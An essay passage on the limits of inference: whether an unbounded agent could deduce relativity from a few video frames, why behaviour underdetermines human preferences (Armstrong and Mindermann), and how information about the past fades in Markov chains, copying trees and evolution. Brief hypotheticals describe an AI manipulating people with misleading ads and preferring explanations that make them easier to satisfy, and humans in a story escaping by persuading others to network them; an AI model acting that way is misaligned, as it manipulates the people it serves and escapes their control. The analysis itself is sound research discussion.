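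His argument about two apples needs correcting. He imagines apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, and gives their attraction as about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which is close to the correct 2.7 × 10⁻¹². He then gives the acceleration as 2 × 10⁻¹² metres per second squared, apparently forgetting to divide by the mass. It should be 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, more than ten times as large. With this correction, the apples would collide in empty space after about 1.2 days instead of five, and each would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds rather than a tenth of a nanometre.

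None of this affects his conclusion, because a webcam can't detect either movement. Titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the apples. He adds that two apples may alter the airflow in a way that draws them together, so even a vast number of videos might not separate the effects.

But he goes too far when he says that two apples falling side by side, with no visible attraction, are evidence against Newtonian gravity. Newton's law with the real value of G also predicts no visible attraction between them. The observation rules out only versions in which G is tens of billions of times larger, and it doesn't change how probable the real law is relative to "everything accelerates downwards".

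Direct evidence for relativity over Newton comes from much larger systems. The point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly more each century than Newtonian theory predicts. titotal gives the discrepancy as 38 arcseconds, though the modern figure is 43, about a hundredth of a degree. Starlight that passes close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. Neither effect would show up in a video of an apple unless the camera happened to record precise astronomical data in the background.

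At the end of his essay, titotal reveals that the two pictures he asked readers to study, of an apple and a field of grass, are computer-generated. The programs that made them contained neither Newtonian gravity nor relativity, so an agent that confidently inferred either theory as the cause of the apple's appearance would have been wrong.

This is a clear case of non-uniqueness, because a photograph and a good enough rendering can be identical in every pixel. The agent might still learn something about real physics. As one commenter replies, somebody must have made the image and shown it to the agent, so the agent could consider which universes contain beings who draw apples. If it reached relativity this way, it would be right about the artist's world, though not about the program.

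### Whether relativity has a head start

Several defenders of Yudkowsky compare the size of a theory with the size of an image. One commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* guesses that a program for general relativity or quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics, would take less than a kilobyte, while images contain megabytes. Another reports that Yudkowsky puts the complexity of the laws of physics at about 500 bits. Three uncompressed colour frames of 1280 by 720 pixels contain about 66 million bits, which would seem to be more than enough data.

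Most of those bits have nothing to do with the fall. If the agent can locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel, there are 7,200 possible heights, so recording one takes about 13 bits and recording three takes fewer than 40. By Yudkowsky's own rule about halving, 40 bits would typically raise a theory's probability by a factor of at most about 2⁴⁰, from 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁴⁶⁰. For the frames to bring relativity to the agent's attention, nearly all of the evidence has to come from something other than the motion, such as the light, the shadows and the apple's existence.

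Physicists discovered much of quantum theory by studying spectra, which give the brightness of light at each of many wavelengths. A webcam records only three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and infinitely many spectra produce the same three numbers. titotal made this point to a commenter who had suggested using the apple's spectrum, and the commenter agreed that the task would be much harder with the image alone than with a spectrograph as well.

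Another reply is that relativity may be the simpler theory. Both theories predict that ordinary masses attract with a force of almost exactly Gm₁m₂/r², so observing that force wouldn't favour either. The commenter who makes this argument asks why Newton should be the default. Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

R_μν − ½Rg_μν + Λg_μν = κT_μν

The terms on the left describe the curvature of space and time, and T_μν describes the matter and energy present. (Λ and κ are constants.)

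titotal answers that Newton's law needs far fewer symbols, and that the equations become very long once someone writes out what each term stands for. He also asks which theory would take fewer lines of code if someone wanted to simulate a falling apple. The commenter replies that this confuses two kinds of simplicity. A program that calculates an apple's path quickly and a short statement of the law are different things, and a simplicity prior rewards only the short statement. As for the hidden definitions, Newton's theory has some too, because it takes flat space for granted. To an agent that had spent the equivalent of many lifetimes on curved geometry, flat space might not seem like the natural starting point.

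titotal later concedes that relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew. Electromagnetic theory and the constant speed of light had already led to special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time, which Newton's instantaneous gravity contradicts. An agent with three frames would not have that knowledge. The commenter, for his part, declines to defend the claim about three frames and says that it may be an overstatement.

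Neither of them shows which theory is shorter. The answer may depend on the programming language the agent uses to measure length, as in the previous section. If the agent did favor relativity over Newton's theory after three frames, it would be because it already favored relativity before seeing them.

The most ambitious defence starts from the apple's existence. One commenter argues that a purely Newtonian world could not contain apples or grass, because they depend on chemistry and therefore on quantum physics. An agent could work out which simple laws lead to living things and discard the rest. Yudkowsky similarly imagines using infinite computing power to simulate every universe with simple physics and pick out those that contain an Earth where the observed events occur.

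This argument uses evidence that the calculation about the fall leaves out, and an unbounded agent would be far better than any human at drawing inferences from it. We can at least imagine the agent reasoning from chemistry to quantum theory and electromagnetism, then to special relativity and a theory of gravity compatible with it. But the agent would first have to infer that the red patch is a living thing and not a drawing, since titotal's rendered apple needed no chemistry. And no physical computer could simulate every simple universe in enough detail to check it for fruit trees.

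### From laws to pixels

A law of gravity alone doesn't predict any pixels. To predict a video, a theory also has to specify a planet with an apple above it, a camera pointing at the apple, and the format in which the camera's output reaches the agent. Rules that connect a description of the world to an agent's observations are called bridge rules. One commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* argues that bridge rules would take up most of the length of any theory considered by AIXI, the ideal agent from the first section. AIXI penalises every bit of a theory's length equally, so it might prefer false laws with short bridge rules to true laws with long ones.

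For example, suppose the true laws take 500 bits, and everything else needed to predict the frames takes a megabyte, or 8 million bits. A rival theory describes a program that draws a red shape and moves it down the screen. Its invented laws take 10,000 bits, but it has no planet or camera to describe, which shortens the rest by one per cent, or 80,000 bits. The rival is 70,500 bits shorter overall, so a simplicity prior favours it by a factor of 2^70,500. Even if the true laws took no bits at all, they would be only 10,000 bits shorter than the rival's laws, which is too little to offset the 80,000.

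A defender of the claim replies that a megabyte of bridge rules might be enough, and that a few images could supply that much information. Nobody in the discussion calculates the length of either theory. The objection is also weaker when the agent compares Newtonian and relativistic accounts of the same scene, because both need almost the same description of the planet, apple and camera, which adds nearly the same length to each. Bridge rules matter most when the agent is deciding whether the frames show real physics or a drawing.

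More video of the same kind wouldn't change this much. titotal asks what the 21st frame of a falling apple adds to the first 20, and notes that in a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera provides hardly more information than a toy one. More varied video would help. A program that draws falling apples needs new rules to draw splashing water, candle flames, magnets and the Moon, and each rule makes the program longer. The true laws of physics already cover all of these, so with enough different scenes they become the shorter explanation.

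The people in *That Alien Message* have a similar advantage before the first star flickers. They know their own universe in detail, and thousands of years of science have given them mathematics and a good idea of what physical laws look like. A commenter on the story observes that an agent with only the frames would have no such experience, so its prior would have to make up for the lack.

### What experiment adds

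Another comment on *That Alien Message* points out that to understand falling, an observer has to drop a rock and compare it with one that nobody dropped. An agent that can act can set up this comparison, but one that only watches has to wait for both cases to occur naturally.

Henry Cavendish did this for gravity in the 1790s. Two apples attract each other too weakly for anyone to notice, but a 160 kg lead ball with its centre 25 cm away would accelerate an apple at 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ metres per second squared, about 6,400 times as much. The motion would still be invisible in three frames, but over ten minutes an apple free to move sideways would travel about 3 cm.

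Cavendish provided this freedom with a torsion balance, a horizontal rod with a small ball at each end, hanging from a thin wire. The wire supported the weight, so the Earth's pull didn't affect the sideways motion, and even a weak sideways force could twist the wire. He placed a heavy lead ball near each small one and then moved the heavy balls to the opposite sides, which made the rod turn the other way. A closed case kept out draughts. The ends of the rod moved by millimetres, so titotal's figure of 50 millionths of a degree for the rotation is far too small. But he is right that nobody could perform such an experiment by accident.

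Several of the tied explanations fail this test. If the laboratory were on an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground simply pulled everything down, moving a lead ball sideways would have no effect on the rod. An agent could then test the rest of Newton's formula by varying the masses and the distances. Once it knew G and the size of the Earth, it could use the apple's acceleration to calculate the Earth's mass, which it could not have determined from the video.

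An agent can usually gather more evidence about a law of physics, because the law that moved the apple is still in force and the agent can keep testing it. The argument against recovery assumed that nothing else correlated with the target reaches the agent, which is therefore usually false for laws of physics. The agent may not even need a laboratory, since with internet access it could read Cavendish's results, and titotal himself says that no real system would be as restricted as the one in his essay. Similarly, the humans in Yudkowsky's story still don't fully know the other universe's physics after millennia of studying the grids, and they escape only after persuading its inhabitants to connect them to a network and reading the physics papers there.

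Experiments take time and equipment, and faster thinking shortens only part of the work. A torsion balance needs minutes to complete a swing, however fast the experimenter thinks. Cavendish's apparatus couldn't have distinguished Newton's theory from Einstein's, because the two predict almost exactly the same force for lead balls at rest. Astronomers found the discrepancy between Mercury's orbit and Newton's theory by comparing observations made over many decades. A new agent could read those observations in an instant, but without them it would have to build a telescope and wait for Mercury to move.

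## Inferring what people want from what they do

Suppose an agent can already predict what a person would do in every possible situation, so it would learn nothing by watching the person longer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even this complete knowledge of behaviour doesn't determine the person's preferences, and that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

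Armstrong and Mindermann study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out which goals would explain the actions. Economists use a similar method called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that both fields assume people choose rationally, apart from influences the observer can't see. The method can work well under that assumption. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when nobody knows how rational the person is.

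### Rewards and planners

A policy, π, is a rule that gives the action a person takes in each situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person values it. A planner, p, is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including the person's reasoning, habits and biases. The forward map runs the planner on the reward function:

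p(R) = π

The agent knows π and wants to find R. Its candidate set contains every pair (p, R) that produces π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove (Theorem 1) that every possible reward function R belongs to at least one planner-reward pair that produces the observed policy π. The proof pairs R with a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π. They also prove that any planner capable of producing π does so for some reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions and very few planners.

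Suppose a canteen offers fruit or cake, and one diner picks fruit when she orders a week ahead but cake when she chooses at the counter. She may want fruit and give in to temptation, or she may want cake and misjudge, a week ahead, what she will enjoy.

She could have picked either dessert in either situation, so there are four possible policies. If a planner can turn each reward function into any of the four, then for every reward function, exactly a quarter of all planners turn it into her policy. (Rounding the rewards keeps the number of planners finite.) An agent that considers all planners equally likely, whatever she wants, therefore learns nothing from her choices about what she wants. The unknown planner hides her reward function as the random key of a one-time pad hides a message.

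This matters if the agent has to act on her behalf. Its regret is the reward the best policy would earn minus the reward its own policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which states that whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret.

To see why, suppose the agent's policy earns V under R, and let V_max and V_min be the most and least that any policy could earn. If the true reward function is R, the agent's regret is V_max − V. If it is −R, the best policy is the one that was worst under R, and the agent's regret is V − V_min. Adding the two gives

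(V_max − V) + (V − V_min) = V_max − V_min

The sum doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so at least one of the two regrets is at least half the sum. Choosing the R with the widest gap between V_max and V_min gives the theorem.

Suppose the agent serves the diner one dessert, worth 1 if it is the dessert she wants and −1 if it isn't. The largest possible regret is 2. An agent that always serves fruit could incur a regret of 2, while one that tosses a coin to choose between the two desserts has an expected regret of 1, whichever dessert she wants. By Theorem 1, her behaviour can't rule out either R or −R. But these are worst-case figures, and the theorem doesn't show that a reward function so bad for the agent is at all likely.

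### Three explanations that fit everyone

An agent with no idea how people make decisions can't work out what they want. In many other problems of this kind, a simplicity prior is enough to get started. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here because three very simple pairs, which they call degenerate, fit any policy. The table shows these pairs for the diner, with a more sensible explanation in the last row.

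| Explanation | Rewards a week ahead (fruit, cake) | Rewards at the counter (fruit, cake) | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows her actual policy, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the option with the higher immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the option with the lower immediate reward |
| Wants fruit but is easily tempted | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher reward a week ahead, but takes cake at the counter |

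All four explanations predict the same desserts, but an AI that tried to maximise her reward would act very differently under each. With the indifferent pair, nothing it did would affect her reward. With the greedy pair, it would make sure she kept choosing exactly as she does now, and with the anti-greedy pair, it would try to stop her. Under the last explanation, it might take the cake off the counter.

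*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by one co-author, contrasts this with physics. It considers a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could change that theory's probability relative to Einstein's, but a physicist could use either one to make predictions, so the choice between them has no practical importance. Two theories of someone's preferences can be just as impossible to distinguish by observation and still lead to vastly different outcomes once an AI acts on them.

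### How much of the simplicity argument is proved

As before, K is the length of the shortest program for an object. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the policy by running one on the other, which takes only a short extra program. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair, in turn, needs only the policy and a few instructions. For the greedy pair these are "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, and 0 for anything else" and "take the highest reward". It follows that

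K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c

where c is the length of the extra instructions.

The size of c depends on the programming language, and someone could rig a language to favour any answer. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "c-reasonable" languages, in which these constructions never add more than c bits. The inequality is a theorem under that condition, but they leave to intuition how small c must be for a language to count as reasonable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) criticises appeals to Occam's razor in general for leaving "simplicity" undefined.

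They prove a similar result about reversing both the planner and the reward function. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), because the two reversals cancel, and its complexity differs by at most c. A simplicity prior therefore barely distinguishes someone who wants fruit and is easily tempted from someone who wants to avoid fruit and is nearly always mistaken about how. It might favour one of them by a few bits, but which one could depend on whether the language has a built-in command for finding the largest number or the smallest.

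These theorems establish less than the paper's title suggests. A difference of c bits can still matter a great deal, because if c is 20, the prior could favour the true pair over each degenerate pair by a factor of about a million. To show that simplicity favours the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true pair to be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is and give informal arguments.

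One argument is that a realistic pair has to specify how irrational a person is in every situation, whereas the greedy pair implies that nobody ever makes a mistake. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A realistic pair would have to specify the size of this effect for chocolate, for wine and for everything else.

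But behaviour is also complicated, and it already reflects all these effects. The important question is whether the true pair needs many more bits than the behaviour does. If the brain really does contain separate wants and a planning process, the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour might simulate both. The theorems don't rule out this case, in which the true pair would be about as simple as any pair could be and the degenerate pairs would probably be slightly longer.

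Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what counts as irrational. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. This is good evidence for the conjecture if the "true" pair is the one human judges would endorse, since identifying it takes information about the judges, but weaker evidence if the true pair is a fact about the person's brain. Their last argument is that people have searched for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success. This is weaker still, because physicists haven't finished their search for the laws of nature either.

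Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent pair remains among the simplest even when the measure also penalises long computations, because running it takes about as long as running the policy. The other two pairs also remain among the simplest if the planner can read the reward function's program. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but someone could get around this requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

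### When the planner is known

If the agent knows the planner, behaviour reveals much more, though usually not everything. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what unlimited data would reveal about the reward function under several standard planners. They call a reward function partially identifiable when the data narrow it down without determining it.

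Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Suppose someone values each step into the future at 0.9 times the step before. Starting from home, she gets a bonus of 9 for entering a café, pays 1 for every further step she stays there, and pays 10 to leave. If she enters and leaves at the next step, her total is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If she stays one step longer, it is 9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10, which is also 0, and staying for ever gives 0 as well. These payments don't affect any decision she makes, so her behaviour can't reveal whether they are part of her reward function. In general, the agent can't detect a change of the form

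R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the present situation, a the action, s′ the next situation and γ the discount, here 0.9. Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation, and in the example it is 10 for the café and 0 elsewhere. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a version of this result and traces it partly to work in econometrics from 2002. An agent that only wants to find her best plan can ignore the ambiguity, because every version of the reward function recommends the same plans.

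Other ambiguities become harmful when circumstances change. Suppose a commuter's bus is equally likely to be early or late. Her choices depend only on the average value of taking the bus, so rewards of 0 for both outcomes fit those choices as well as 100 for early and −100 for late. If a new timetable makes the bus always late, taking it is worth 0 under the first set of rewards and −100 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the odds change like this, for any average value of the affected actions, there is a reward function that gives them that value and still fits the old behaviour.

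A person who makes random mistakes can reveal more about their preferences than one who never does. In a common model of noisy choice, called Boltzmann rationality, a mistake is less likely the more value the person would lose by it. In one version, someone who values fruit 1 unit more than cake picks it 73 per cent of the time, and someone who values it 2 units more picks it 88 per cent of the time. These frequencies show how strong the preference is, whereas people who never made mistakes would pick fruit every time in both cases. This works only if the agent inferring the preferences knows exactly how the noise behaves, and Skalse and colleagues note that real people rarely fit the model perfectly.

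Observing the commuter under the new timetable would show which version of her rewards was right. Armstrong and Mindermann emphasise that an unknown planner is a different kind of problem, because the agent in their argument already knows what the person would do under every timetable. Beliefs raise a similar difficulty, since a person's choices depend on what she expects as well as what she wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an AI's past behaviour determines its model of the world, and which future actions remain possible for it.

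### Looking inside the brain and asking questions

The agent could also examine the person's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong poker hand against Bob. There are 45 cards she can't see, so Bob could have any of 990 hands, and only one of them beats hers. Bob has been betting as though he has that hand, but Alice calls. She might call because she wants money and expects to win based on the odds, or because she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and trusts his confidence enough to expect to lose.

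Suppose Alice's brain ran a short program. Someone reading it could tell whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above or below one half, but only if they knew which quantity in the program represented that estimate. Nothing in her brain would label it.

This seems partly an ordinary scientific problem. Researchers could change the cards or Bob's manner and observe which signals in Alice's brain respond. Such evidence can rule out some of the candidates as descriptions of how a person works. For example, if the diner's brain compares the value of the two desserts before every choice, it doesn't work like the indifferent planner. The argument against recovery assumes that the agent has no other evidence about the target, but an agent that can examine brains has evidence beyond behaviour.

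It is less clear that a scan would settle what the diner wants. It might reveal one process that favours fruit when lunch is a week away and another that favours cake when she can smell it. The scan would show how the two interact, but not which is her real preference.

Someone who eats cake might say she regrets it, but speaking is also behavior, so a complete policy already includes what she says. She may say it because it is true or because the people at her table expect it, and there are planners that fit either explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values change with trivial details such as question order, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

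People's feedback can be useful even when they make mistakes, if the agent knows what those mistakes are. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a person who evaluates code written by an AI and misunderstands some of it. In one example, an agent that knows how she misreads the code can work out from her feedback what she values. In another, her feedback fits both her true values and a reward function that favours security flaws.

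### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and that it can't derive these normative assumptions from observation alone. One might be that people are usually right when they calmly describe something as a mistake. People judge one another's preferences every day and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions of this kind.

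An agent might instead learn how people turn wants into actions from examples where it knows what they wanted. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses methods that learn models of behaviour from known rewards. MRI networks learn from slow, complete scans in a similar way, but nobody has a complete record of someone's preferences. Researchers can pay volunteers to pursue a stated goal, but they then have to assume that the volunteers plan their own lives in the same way. Otherwise they have to ask human judges what the people in the examples wanted, and the agent then also learns the judges' normative assumptions.

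The choice of assumptions can have serious consequences, because very different conclusions about what people want can fit everything they do. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines an AI deciding that a man who drinks a lot of coffee doesn't really want it and drinks it because of some limitation, which sounds reasonable. But an AI could also conclude that people who have never taken heroin really want it, since they would want more if they tried it, and that they are mistaken not to try it.

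Manipulation raises the same problem. If an AI shows people misleading advertisements and they buy the product, it could infer that they wanted the product all along, or that the advertisements made them act against their wishes. A complete policy includes how people respond to advertisements, but it fits both explanations. An AI that aims to satisfy as many wants as possible has a reason to prefer whichever explanation makes people easier to satisfy.

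### Whether any information is missing

Brcic and Yampolskiy list limits on deducing preferences among the proven impossibility results, in the class where information is lost because different inputs can produce the same output. This classification is right if each person has a definite reward function that their planner obscures. The diner's real preference would then be a fact, like the result of an unseen die roll, though her brain still exists and the agent can study it.

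*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, another follow-up, treats preferences as an interpretation that people place on one another's behaviour, not as facts of this kind. The interpretation feels natural because humans evolved to make the same one. A superintelligence that could predict people perfectly might conclude that they are fully rational, and "it would not be wrong".

On this view, the agent is like a surveyor who has measured every metre of a county but can't say how many hills it has, because nobody has decided how high a hill has to be. The argument against recovery assumes that success means identifying the actual target, but here there is no actual target until somebody defines one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related criticism of methods that treat a person's utility function (a numerical measure of everything they value) as an unknown quantity. It draws on the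 philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values have no common scale. If he was right, the single function these methods try to estimate doesn't exist.

A commenter on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* objects that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is factually wrong. He compares preferences to temperature. We can assign larger numbers to hotter things or to colder ones, and in 1742 Anders Celsius proposed a scale on which water boils at 0 and freezes at 100. The choice of scale is arbitrary, but steam is hotter than ice either way. Similarly, if both R and −R fit someone's behaviour, this may show only that the numbers are arbitrary.

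This reply is strong for agony, because a superintelligence that understood what suffering is like could check the numbers against that understanding, just as we can check an unfamiliar thermometer by putting it in ice. The essay questions whether a generic outside observer would see human preferences as objective at all, and the exchange doesn't settle whether facts about experience would be enough.

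The reply doesn't help as much with the diner. She may genuinely look forward to fruit a week ahead and also enjoy cake at the counter. An agent could know both facts, and every detail of her brain, without knowing which should count as what she wants. It could work out the answer under any definition she gave it, but the definition she chose might depend on whether it asked her a week ahead or at the counter.

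## How traces of the past fade

An agent that wants to know more about the diner can offer her another lunch, but nobody can rerun a past event with one thing changed, as Cavendish could with his experiment by moving the lead balls. Whether the agent can get more information about a past target therefore depends on which traces survive and how much each one still reveals.

### A single trace

In Sober and Steel's two-state system from the second section, a present state of 0 favoured a past state of 0 over a past state of 1 by a factor of 48. The statistician Richard Royall suggested a ratio of 8 as the boundary between weak and strong evidence, so a ratio of 48 is very strong evidence.

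That figure is for a single step. If the same process repeats for n steps, the ratio becomes

(1 + 2 × 0.94ⁿ) / (1 − 0.94ⁿ)

The likelihood ratio is 48 after one step, 9.3 after five and 7.7 after six, which is below Royall's boundary. After a hundred steps it is 1.006, so the present state is almost equally probable whichever state came first.

The Markov Chain Convergence Theorem generalises this. Sober and Steel state it for a system with a finite number of states that meets four conditions:

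1. The probabilities of moving from one state to another never change.
2. The system can get from any state to any other, though perhaps not in one step.
3. The system doesn't move in a fixed cycle. It is enough that it can always stay where it is for a step.
4. The present state screens off the earlier history from the future, as in the second section.

Under these conditions, the mutual information between past and present approaches zero exponentially fast as the time between them grows. The data processing inequality implies that it never increases over that time.

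Systems that don't meet the conditions can retain information about their past for ever. A lamp that switches between red and green every second follows a fixed cycle, so anyone who sees its colour now can work out its colour at any earlier second. If a trait dies out in a population and no mutation can bring it back, the population can't return to its earlier states, and its present make-up remains evidence about its past, however distant.

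The speed of the loss matters more than the limit to anyone studying a finite past. Sober and Steel point out that life on Earth is only 3.8 billion years old.

### How many witnesses make up for the loss

The loss is easy to calculate for a simpler chain. Suppose a system is equally likely to start in either of two states and switches states with probability 0.01 at each step. The correlation between its first state and its state after t steps is (1 − 2 × 0.01)ᵗ, or 0.98ᵗ. After 100 steps this is about 0.13. The present state then matches the original 56.6 per cent of the time and gives about 0.013 bits of information about it.

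One such trace provides almost no evidence, but an event can leave many. Suppose that several traces, or witnesses, start in the original state and then flip independently. With 101 witnesses, each 100 steps from the event, an agent that goes with the majority would be right about 91 per cent of the time. The last column of the table gives the number of witnesses the agent needs to be right 99 per cent of the time.

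| Steps since the event | One witness is right | Bits per witness | Witnesses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.56 | 5 |
| 50 | 68.2% | 0.098 | about 37 |
| 100 | 56.6% | 0.013 | about 300 |
| 200 | 50.9% | 0.0002 | about 17,500 |

Once the correlation is small, the number of witnesses has to double about every 17 steps to keep the same accuracy. A cleverer method would not help here, because following the majority is already the best possible way to guess when the witnesses are independent and equally reliable and the two original states are equally likely.

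However, the witnesses must be independent. If only one medieval copy of a lost book survives, printing a thousand copies of it today adds no information about the original, because they all repeat the same scribe's mistakes. Copies made from the original before it was lost are much more useful.

### When copying outruns error

Species and manuscripts multiply by repeated copying, so their descendants share some errors and not others. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, worked out when such a family preserves information about its founder. In their model, the founder has one of two states, chosen at random, and every member passes its state to b children. Each time the state is passed on, it flips with probability e. An investigator sees only the latest generation.

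If b(1 − 2e)² is greater than 1, the investigator's best guess about the founder remains better than chance by a fixed margin, however many generations pass. If it is less than 1, the advantage shrinks to nothing. The critical flip probability is

e = (1 − 1/√b) / 2

If each parent has two children, the family tolerates a flip rate of up to about 14.6 per cent. The limit rises to 21.1 per cent with three children each and 34.2 per cent with ten.

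*Survey*, Mossel's overview of the problem, shows where the formula comes from with a short calculation. If one state counts as +1 and the other as −1, and the founder was +1, the expected total over the bⁿ members of generation n is bⁿ(1 − 2e)ⁿ. Random variation in the total is at least on the order of the square root of bⁿ, or bⁿᐟ². Dividing the expected total by bⁿᐟ² gives [b(1 − 2e)²]ⁿᐟ², which shrinks as n grows when b(1 − 2e)² is below 1.

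Above the threshold, the ratio stays bounded, so the founder's state never becomes certain. This is because an error in an early generation passes to a large share of all later descendants and adds to the variation. Mossel's calculation shows that with two children per parent and a flip probability of 10 per cent, the success rate never falls below 72 per cent. For a single line of descent with the same flip probability, it would fall to 50.001 per cent after 50 generations.

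At a flip probability of 20 per cent, the same family is below the threshold. After 50 generations it has about a quadrillion living members, but together they carry less than a ten-millionth of a bit of information about the founder. This follows from a proof by Evans and colleagues that the members' joint information about the founder is at most the sum of what each carries alone.

The method of inference matters near the threshold. Biologists often use parsimony, which picks the history with the fewest changes. Mossel reports that on a tree with two children per parent, parsimony eventually does no better than chance once flips reach 12.5 per cent. Between 12.5 and 14.6 per cent, a simple majority vote of the descendants still extracts usable information that parsimony misses. An agent with unlimited computation would calculate the probability of each founder exactly, which can improve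 on the majority vote but doesn't move the threshold for this two-state process.

The theory is less complete for processes with more than two states. Mossel describes some in which the number of descendants in each state gives no lasting information about the founder, but the arrangement of those states on the tree does. The shape of the tree also affects how much the descendants reveal. Descendants that all branch separately from the founder share no errors, and Sober and Steel say that in the symmetric two-state process they always reveal more than the same number connected through intermediate ancestors, but that there are exceptions with five or more states.

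As the second section explained, the present can hold more information about an ancient event than about a recent one. In the chain that flips one time in a hundred, 300 independent witnesses to an event 100 steps ago identify the original state 99 per cent of the time. Two witnesses to an event 50 steps ago identify it only 68 per cent of the time, the same as one witness, because they cancel out when they disagree. Accuracy depends on how many separate lines began before the information had faded.

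### Natural selection and drift

So far, errors have been equally likely in both directions, but in evolution they often aren't. Sober and Steel ask how different kinds of selection affect what we can infer about the past from the present. They use the Moran model, in which a population of fixed size N is made up of individuals with either trait A or trait B. At each step, one individual copies itself and one dies. The process is called drift if chance alone determines which ones, and selection if their traits affect the odds.

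Suppose every individual now has trait A. How strongly does this favour the hypothesis that i individuals had it at some time in the past over the hypothesis that only j did? With no mutation and unlimited time, the ratio under drift is i/j. Under steady selection it is

(1 − cⁱ) / (1 − cʲ)

where c is below 1 if selection favours A and above 1 if selection favours B. The table applies these formulas, and the corresponding ones for selection that depends on how common a trait is, to a population of 100. It compares a past in which 50 individuals had trait A with one in which 5 did.

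| Process | Ratio in favour of 50 over 5 |
|---|---|
| Selection for the rarer trait | 1.00000001 |
| Selection for A (c = 0.9) | 2.4 |
| Drift | 10 |
| Selection against A (c = 1.1) | 191 |
| Selection for the commoner trait | 8 × 10²² |

When selection favours A, the trait would probably have taken over from either starting point, so its success is little evidence of where it started. When selection favours whichever trait is more common, a trait carried by only five individuals would almost certainly have died out, so the present population is overwhelming evidence against that past. Sober and Steel prove that the order of the three steady cases holds in general. They also prove that, if j is below half the population, selection for the more common trait preserves more evidence than drift does, and selection for the rarer trait preserves less. Where the last row ranks relative to selection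 against A depends on the numbers chosen.

Charles Darwin similarly noticed that useless or harmful resemblances are much better evidence of common ancestry than useful ones. Whales and fish both have fins, for example, but fins are so useful for swimming that unrelated animals can easily acquire them.

The table covers only one observation, a population that is all A. Selection against A seldom produces such a population. With c = 1.1 and 50 individuals to begin with, it does so less than one per cent of the time, so an investigator would rarely have such good evidence. Mutation lets a lost trait return, so when it is included, all five processes meet the conditions of the convergence theorem and the evidence eventually fades under each of them. Sober and Steel show that if mutation is rare enough, the same ordering holds over long but finite times when they compare a past with nearly all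 A to one with almost none.

### Particles that forget and particles that remember

Physical systems lose information in a similar way. A University of Notre Dame press release gives the example of a sugar cube in water. Someone who knows the cube's shape can easily predict how sweet the water will be over time, but someone given only the sweet water can't work out the cube's shape.

The release accompanied a paper by two physicists. Rupprecht and Vural (2018), in *Limits on Inferring the Past*, define retrodiction entropy as the uncertainty about a system's initial state that remains after someone measures its final state. On average it is

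S_R = S₀ − I(X₀;X_t)

where S₀ is the uncertainty about the initial state X₀ before the measurement, and X_t is the final state. This is the conditional entropy from the second section, applied to time. Because mutual information is the same in both directions, it follows that

S_R = S_T − (S_t − S₀)

Here S_T is the uncertainty about the final state for someone who knows the initial one, and S_t is the uncertainty about the final state for someone who doesn't.

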